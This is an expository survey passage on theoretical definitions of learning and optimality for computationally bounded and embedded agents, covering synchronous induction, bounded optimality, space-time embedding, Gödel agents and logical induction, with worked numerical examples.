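All of this concerns worlds whose bits may take longer and longer to generate. Zimmermann and Cremers call a sequence synchronous if it has a program whose generator time for n bits is at most a constant multiple of n. Since n² eventually exceeds any such multiple, it eventually bounds the generator time. If a program takes 1,000 steps per bit, for example, n² is a bound from the thousandth bit on. RCA₀ proves that the computation of n² always halts, so the learner for RCA₀ learns every synchronous sequence.

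Any computable sequence becomes synchronous if the record also shows the passing of time. At every step of a clock, one writes 10 if the world has printed a 0, 11 if it has printed a 1, and 00, a tick, if it has printed nothing. Zimmermann and Cremers, in *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective*, the slides for the paper, give this example:

| Clock step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
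| Bit printed | 0 | – | – | 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Record | 10 | 00 | 00 | 10 | 11 | 00 | 10 | 10 |

The bits alone are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The record also shows that the second bit took three clock steps and the fourth took two. A program can generate the record by running the world's program one step at a time and writing two symbols after each step. If this takes 20 machine steps per clock step, the generator time for n symbols is 10n, even if the intervals between bits grow like the Ackermann function.

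Recording the ticks lets the learner refute a program that has stopped printing. Suppose a program prints one 0 and then gets stuck. If the record contains only bits, nothing can refute this program, because it never makes another forecast. If the program also has to account for the ticks, it forecasts 00 at every later clock step, and the 10 at step 4 refutes it. A slow program forecasts a certain number of ticks followed by a bit, so a bit that arrives early or late refutes it. The learner no longer has to know whether a program will ever print again, because every program makes a forecast at every clock step.

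With a clock, the learner doesn't need the axioms. Each hypothesis consists of a program p and a whole number c. It runs p for c steps per symbol and prints a 0 whenever p hasn't produced the symbol by then. Such a hypothesis always produces a next symbol, and a program can list all of them. The ordinary Bayesian mixture over these pairs is therefore computable to any accuracy, and the ordinary loss bound applies to it.

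Suppose each pair has weight 2^(−ℓ)/(c(c + 1)). If a 100-bit program with c = 8 generates the record, the mixture's total loss is at most 100·ln 2 + ln 72, or about 73.6. This bound limits a predictor that always guesses the more likely symbol to 106 mistakes, but it doesn't determine when they occur. The 2012 theorem gives no such number.

The slides conclude that if the learner has an internal clock, "Effective universal induction is possible!" This is true when the record includes the clock's ticks, but Putnam's argument still applies if it contains only bits.

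The two problems also require different forecasts. Suppose a world prints one bit every million clock steps. A predictor that always forecasts a tick is almost always right but learns nothing about the bits. The learner eventually learns to predict the bits too, but to forecast the next bit a million clock steps ahead, it has to extend the record with its own forecasts, tick by tick. In Solomonoff's original problem, the next forecast is always of the next bit, however long the world takes to produce it.

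### Noise, actions and faster worlds

The 2012 results cover only deterministic sequences. Suppose a world alternates between 1 and 0, but noise flips one bit in a hundred. The learner permanently discards the program "alternates" at the first flipped bit, even though that program's forecasts would be right 99% of the time. Zimmermann and Cremers expect their results to extend to random worlds, but leave the question open.

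The learner also doesn't act. The program that generates the sequence takes no input, so the theorem doesn't cover worlds that respond to the learner's forecasts or actions. It therefore doesn't address problems such as exploration and traps.

The clock also has to keep up with the world's computation. Zimmermann and Cremers define synchrony for a sequential machine, which does one thing at a time, and note that the choice of machine may matter for models such as cellular automata, in which many cells update at once. Suppose activity in a row of cells spreads by one cell in each direction per clock step. After n steps, 2n + 1 cells are active, and a sequential machine needs roughly n² updates to simulate all n steps. If no shortcut exists, a record of this world isn't synchronous. The RCA₀ learner can still learn it, because RCA₀ also proves that a program computing n³ always halts. But if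 a world did an Ackermann-like amount of work between two clock steps, the number of clock steps would no longer indicate how much it had computed. Zimmermann and Cremers consider synchrony natural as long as the environment isn't malicious.

Later work supports the idea that information about running time removes the obstacle. In *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, Papazov and Flammarion (2025) don't cite the 2012 paper but reach a similar result for functions. Their learner sees pairs of inputs and outputs in any order and has to settle on a correct program after finitely many mistakes. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can do this for all computable functions. Papazov and Flammarion show that an algorithm can do it when the functions' running time has a known type of limit, as it does for all functions computable in polynomial time.

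Without such a limit, it is enough for each observation to come with a rough upper bound on how long the computation took, correct up to an unknown constant factor. For example, a robot could type an input into a terminal and use its internal clock to time the answer. Such a bound is also enough for functions that are undefined for some inputs, as long as the learner sees only inputs on which the computation halts. For computers other than Turing machines, the result assumes that a Turing machine can simulate any physical computer with a computable limit on the slowdown.

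Their learner searches for the smallest Turing machine that fits the observations and their time bounds. With two tape symbols, there are about 6 × 10^14 machines with five states and more than 10^35 with ten. The search time therefore grows faster than exponentially with the size of the machine it has to find. They leave agents that interact with reactive environments to future research.

### The world still waits for the learner

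Zimmermann and Cremers introduce synchrony by pointing out that in real learning situations, neither the learner nor the environment stops while the other is computing. But their definition limits how many steps the environment's generator takes per symbol and sets no limit for the learner.

The learner needs far more time than the world. At step n it may have to run up to 2^n programs. Even if each program is limited to n² steps, the forecast after 50 symbols can take 2^50 × 2,500 steps, or nearly 3 × 10^18. A world that takes ten steps per symbol would print about 3 × 10^17 more symbols in that time. The forecast can arrive before the symbol it predicts only if the world waits. The setup is therefore still turn-based, with an added record of how long the world took on each turn.

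A learner with a fixed limit on steps per forecast couldn't have the same guarantee. Suppose it spends at most 1,000 steps on each forecast. Its contrarian, which computes each forecast and outputs the opposite bit, needs perhaps 1,010 steps per bit. The contrarian's sequence is therefore synchronous, but the learner never learns it. Zimmermann and Cremers don't discuss this case, but the result follows from the contrarian argument of Legg and colleagues.

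The 2012 learner escapes its own contrarian only because it is so slow. Suppose a contrarian must compute the learner's forecast for the 51st symbol to contradict it, and this takes 3 × 10^18 steps. The clock keeps adding ticks to the record during the computation, so the 51st symbol is long past when the contrarian finishes. Now the world has the computational lag, but if the learner had to keep to the same clock, its forecast would be just as late.

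In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, a later paper by Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, the agent and the environment do run at the same time. Both are finite-state machines, and they exchange a symbol at every step. If the agent needs several steps for a calculation, its outputs in the meantime count as its actions. Zimmermann and colleagues ask which agent in a given family has the smallest worst-case shortfall across a given set of environments, and call it a Gödel agent. They don't claim that any agent in this framework learns every computable world.

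## What can optimality mean for a program that its world runs?

If a world runs an agent's program, the agent's rewards can depend on the program itself as well as on the agent's actions. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that no agent can then be asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. For any agent π, there is an environment that stores a copy of π's program and compares it with the program it is running. It gives a reward of 0 forever if the two match and 1 forever if they differ, so every other agent does better than π there.

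Agents that keep exploring can be asymptotically optimal in environments that are separate from them and receive only their actions. Random exploration doesn't help in an environment that can identify the agent's program.

Changing the program may not help either. If the environment checks the program at every step, the agent could insert an instruction that does nothing and get 1 from then on. But the environment could instead check only at the start and store the result, so later changes would make no difference. Asymptotic optimality as defined for separate environments would not count this loss, because it compares the agent with the best that any policy could still achieve, which is 0 after the check. Orseau and Ring compare agents from their first step, so their comparison includes the loss.

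### Is this a fair test?

A copy of π with one idle instruction added has the same beliefs as π and takes the same actions, yet it gets the maximum reward. One could call the environment unfair for this reason and exclude it, but it is hard to find a condition that does so without also excluding what makes embedded agents interesting.

The most obvious condition is that rewards may depend only on the agent's actions. This excludes the punishing environment, but also the effects of heat, radiation damage and late answers, so it brings back the dualistic model. A weaker condition would let rewards depend on side effects such as running time and memory use, but not on the program's text. An environment could then still punish exactly π's running time. The weaker condition would also exclude some fair environments, such as a bank that reads a trading program to find out whether it would repay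 a loan.

Any deterministic program π can still be outperformed in some environment, even if environments may read a program only to work out what it would do and must give the same rewards to programs that would always act the same. For example, an environment that meets this condition could run the agent's program on a thousand imaginary situations, give a reward of 0 if all the answers match π's, and give more if any answer differs.

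Another approach is to keep such environments but give them little weight. If the shortest description of π takes 10,000 bits, an environment that singles out π needs about that many, so its weight is around 2^(−10,000). Much shorter environments can punish every program that begins with a 1, but equally short ones punish every program that begins with a 0. The two roughly cancel in an average over all environments, unless the reference machine strongly favours one of them.

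*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI's optimality was already defined as an average across environments. Orseau and Ring's result rules out an agent that is at least as good as every other agent in every environment, but not one that is best on average. The average still needs a new definition, because AIXI's formula doesn't include the agent's program or the time it takes to run.

### The best program for a given machine

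A definition that includes computing time is older than AIXI. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from a machine M that runs the agent's program one time step at a time while the environment continues to change. If the program hasn't reached a decision, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action. The designer has a set of possible environments E with probabilities p(E), and a utility function that assigns a value to each possible course of events. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for M has a higher expected utility:

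```
l_opt  =  arg max_l  Σ_E p(E) · V(l, M, E)      over all programs l that run on M
```

V(l, M, E) is the utility of what happens when machine M runs program l in environment E. This formula maximises over programs rather than over actions, as AIXI does, so a program that finds excellent actions too late gets a low score.

Russell and Subramanian's example is chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. A program that searches every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold at most 2^67,108,864 different programs. Most of them don't play legal chess. At least one has the best expected result under tournament conditions, but nobody knows which.

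Smaller problems have known solutions. Suppose a machine can use three rules to choose an action. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and when it comes, the machine takes the best action it has found.

| Program | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 5-second rule | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
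| 7-second rule | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| 2-second rule, then 5-second rule | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The most accurate rule isn't the best program, because it meets the deadline only 30% of the time. On a machine twice as fast, it would beat the 5-second rule, 0.455 to 0.375. Russell and Subramanian applied the method to a simulated mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of rules did about 7% better than the best single rule, with no extra computing power.

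They also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine k times faster, it does at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on the original machine, in all environments above some level of complexity. The same k must work for all of these environments. Allowing a faster machine makes the standard depend less on hardware details, but it assumes that the environment doesn't speed up too. That is reasonable for a letter sorter, but it is less clear what the standard would mean for a program whose opponent runs on the same hardware.

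### Putting the program inside the world

In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the environment can make the agent late but can't damage its machine or change its program. Orseau and Ring remove this protection in two stages.

In the first stage, called space embedding, the environment stores the agent's program and memory. At each step, the current program proposes the next program, and the environment returns the one that will actually run. This may be the proposed program, an improved version installed by a human engineer, or a corrupted one. An imaginary device with unlimited computing power runs each program and delivers the result immediately, so the agent never lags behind its environment.

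In the second stage, space-time embedding, the environment also does the agent's computing. The agent has no separate device and no time limit of its own, since the environment's dynamics determine how much it can compute. π_t now means the contents of the agent's part of the world at time t, and the definition is

```
π*  =  arg max V(π_1)      over all starting programs π_1 of at most l bits

V(π_1…π_{t−1})  =  Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_1…π_{t−1}) · [γ_t·u(π_1…π_t) + V(π_1…π_t)]
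```

Here ρ is the designer's probability distribution over what the world will do next, which the agent need not share. It can be a universal mixture or a more specific model. The utility u is between 0 and 1, and the weights γ_t add up to 1, so the total stays finite. The formula adds up the weighted utility over each possible future of the agent's part of the world, then averages over those futures.

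AIXI's formula contains a maximum for every cycle because the agent chooses again each time. This formula contains only one, over starting programs, and someone has to find the best program before the agent exists. Orseau and Ring accept that the only genuine choice therefore belongs to whoever writes π_1. After that, the world computes the consequences of those bits, which looks like the agent choosing. The limit l is the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. It applies only at the start, so the agent may grow later.

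This also avoids a regress. An embedded agent that calculates the effects of its actions has to include the effects of calculating them. The formula instead gives each starting program the value that results from running it in the world. The best program may reason about itself or not, whichever works better.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends only on its current state and its eight neighbours. With l = 10,000, the designer sets a square of 100 by 100 cells, and the surrounding cells can be in any state. The square contains a pattern called the heart. The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may enter from outside and destroy the heart.

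For example, suppose the heart is intact at the first step that counts, and the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. A design that keeps the heart intact with probability 0.9 per step has a value of 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.53. A design that detects gliders and deflects them might raise the probability to 0.99 and the value to about 0.92. The designer should choose the second design, provided it fits into the square. Neither design needs to represent the heart's importance. The agent may also drift away from its original cells. The utility could instead count the live cells on the whole grid.

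The punishing environment causes no special difficulty here, because it is one of the possibilities in ρ, and a designer who considers it likely will write a different program. But the result still depends on the prior, as AIXI's behaviour does, and Orseau and Ring concede that we have very little insight into ρ, which stands for the universe we live in.

### Does the definition assume too little?

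Wyeth and Hutter say that space-time embedding seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The Game of Life supports their doubt. A block of four live cells stays unchanged forever if the surrounding cells are all dead. A heart of this shape, with nothing else in the square, gets the maximum utility, although it has no senses and never learns. Any intelligence in the best program has to come from the choice of ρ and u.

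Orseau and Ring partly anticipate this. They say an agent in dangerous enough surroundings would have to react in sophisticated ways. They accept that their framework may be a step back from Russell's for narrow tasks, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations, but they think it is more realistic for general intelligence, since real agents can die.

A later proposal adds assumptions about both the world and the goal. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, require the world to be able to run any program and to follow the same local rule everywhere, as the Game of Life does. They replace reward with a quantity called interactivity:

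```
interactivity  =  K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)
```

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and in the second term that program also gets the past behaviour as input. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because both terms are small. An agent that acts on coin flips also scores close to zero, because its past behaviour doesn't help predict what it will do. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but learnable from past behaviour.

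Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity. Since K is incomputable, they also define a practical version of interactivity, which measures how much continued learning reduces the agent's errors in predicting its own experience. An agent that stops learning can't be optimal by this measure, though that is nearly true by definition. In their test, agents observed only their own actions. A deep linear network sustained its interactivity, while that of a network with the usual nonlinear units collapsed.

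We can infer more about what an agent will be like from interactivity than from Orseau and Ring's formula, but less about whether it will do anything useful. An agent could produce intricate, learnable patterns while gliders destroyed its heart. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent with high interactivity has the capacity to learn other goals.

### The smallest worst-case loss

The Gödel agents of Zimmermann and colleagues need no probabilities at all. The designer chooses a family of agents, a family of environments and a score for each pairing. An agent's loss in an environment is the best score that any agent in the family gets there, minus its own. A Gödel agent is one whose largest loss is as small as possible. Here is an example with invented scores:

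| Agent | Score in a slow world | Score in a fast world | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks for a long time | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Reacts at once | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Thinks briefly | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The third agent is the Gödel agent, although it isn't the best in either world. Because agent and environment run on a shared clock, an agent can score higher by finding the same action sooner, which would make no difference in a turn-based framework.

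If there are finitely many agents and the scores are bounded, a Gödel agent always exists, even for infinitely many environments. If there are also infinitely many agents, then for any ε > 0 some agent comes within ε of the smallest possible loss.

In a small simulation, Zimmermann and colleagues drew 500 random environments with five internal states each and gave every state a random score between 0 and 10. They then drew 100,000 random agents of each size from two to eight internal states, ran every agent in every environment for 100 steps and averaged the scores. The best agent's estimated loss fell as agents got more states, but each added state helped less. The loss stayed between 5.4 and 6 points, so even the best agents scored far below another agent in at least one environment.

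They describe this result as preliminary, and the flattening may be partly due to the sampling. With six possible inputs and four possible outputs, there are 65,536 two-state agents, so 100,000 draws cover most of them. There are about 10^48 eight-state agents, so the best of 100,000 draws may be far from the best possible.

The worst-case standard is also more vulnerable than an average to unfair environments. An environment with enough states can simulate a given agent, give a reward of 0 as long as the actions it receives match the simulation, and give 10 forever after the first difference. If the family contains such an environment for every agent, then over a long enough run every agent's largest loss is close to 10, and the standard hardly distinguishes between them. So this definition needs a judgment about which environments are fair, which the designer makes by choosing the family.

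Zimmermann and colleagues also propose scoring an agent by its chance of never reaching some ruinous state. This avoids choosing a planning horizon or discount factor, an arbitrary number that affects which agent counts as best. The chance can be positive even over infinite time. For instance, suppose an insurance company has a capital of 1 and collects 0.2 per unit of time. Claims arrive at random, on average every two units, and average 0.2 each. The company has a 4% chance of ever going bankrupt, so its score is 0.96. The heart example would need no weights γ_t if it were scored this way.

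### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

An embedded agent often has beliefs about computations it has no time to finish, including the world's and its own. *Logical Induction* (2016) gives a standard for such beliefs. Each day, the reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, such as "this program prints a 1 at step one million". The standard treats each probability as the price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit.

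The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls a trader efficiently computable if its computing time on day n is at most polynomial in n, but notes that this particular limit isn't crucial.

For example, suppose that every day the reasoner prices the claim that some distant digit of √2 is even at 0.3. If half of these digits are even, a trader who buys one share a day pays 0.3 and gets back 0.5 on average. The trader's profit grows without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep that price. Its prices have to reflect the pattern even if it can't compute the digits in time.

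The known algorithm lists all efficient traders and combines them into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day. It then looks for prices at which the supertrader would not trade. For instance, if the supertrader would buy below 0.6 and sell above it, the price is 0.6.

No algorithm could do this in polynomial time. The sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 1/2" shows why. If the reasoner computed its prices in polynomial time, an efficient trader could compute them too and would know whether the sentence was true. The trader would buy if the price was below 1/2 and sell otherwise, gaining at least 1/2 every day. This trader is a version of Putnam's contrarian. A logical inductor avoids the loss by running slower than all the traders it has to withstand, and by keeping the price so close to 1/2 that they can't tell whether it is below 1/2.

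The standard concerns only beliefs, so it doesn't determine how an agent should act on them. It also applies only in the limit. A logical inductor may assign a sentence an inaccurate probability for a very long time before improving it, so the standard is little help to an agent that must act quickly, such as a robot in traffic.

### Who does the searching?

Each of these definitions picks out something good from a large set of candidates, but they assign the search to different parties.

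| Standard | Who searches, and among what | Taken as given | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded optimality | The designer, among programs for one machine | The machine, the utility and the probabilities of environments | Damage to the machine or the program |
| Space embedding | The designer, among starting programs | ρ, u and unlimited computing power | Computing time |
| Space-time embedding | The designer, among starting programs of up to l bits | ρ, u and the weights γ_t | A way to find the best program |
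| Gödel agent | The designer, among a family of agents | Both families and the score | How likely each environment is, and damage to the agent |
| Logical induction | The reasoner, among efficient traders | The limit on traders and a source of proofs | Actions and deadlines |

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, objects to ideals of rationality that rest on a search for the best strategy. Let S be the set of strategies that an agent could carry out, and let R be the rule "find the best strategy in S, given your observations, and follow it". Following R would work very well, but R is usually not in S. For Solomonoff's predictor, S contains computable strategies and R is incomputable. For logical induction, S contains polynomial-time strategies and R is slower.

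Any agent that someone can build is a single member of S. If averaging over models is a good idea, some members of S already do it as far as is practical. R's only added advantage is that it does so to an impractical degree. nostalgebraist therefore rejects the usual description of good practical agents as approximations to the ideal. A strong chess player may make the same moves as someone who consults every chess player in the world and weights their advice by past results, without even approximately consulting anyone.

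Demski and Garrabrant want to understand embedded agents as well as we understand dualistic ones. On nostalgebraist's view, no theory of the same type can achieve this, because R can have feasible implications only if S leaves out something feasible.

One commenter on the post objected that the universal mixture belongs to the class it mixes over if that class contains all lower semicomputable predictors, so R can be in S. Another brought up reflective oracles, which put an agent and its rivals at the same level of computability. nostalgebraist hadn't known about these results and accepted that they were relevant. But they explain only why a reflective AIXI is well designed, and nostalgebraist replied that they can't show whether a real robot is well designed.

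A third commenter compared R to practical methods that search through designs for neural networks, though these try only a small sample of the candidates. nostalgebraist answered that ideas of this kind came from practice first, as Occam's razor came before Solomonoff, and that nobody derived neural networks from Bayesian principles. Someone else noted that a local procedure that takes little computation can reach the same result as a complete search. For instance, you can learn the bias of a coin by counting the heads.

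The objection is strong against the idea that an agent should imitate AIXI or a logical inductor, but weaker if the designer does the searching, because the designer may have far more time than the agent. The letter sorter has seconds to read an address, but its designer can spend days comparing sequences of rules. Russell and Subramanian also give a guarantee for rules the designer must learn from examples. If each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program is within 0.04 of the bounded-optimal one. This theory has feasible implications because its set of candidates is small and leaves out most feasible programs, as nostalgebraist's argument requires.

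Space-time embedding has no such restriction. A square of 100 by 100 cells has 2^10,000 possible starting patterns, and no designer could test them all. Orseau and Ring point out that the programmers are also part of the environment, so they can't use more computing power than it provides.
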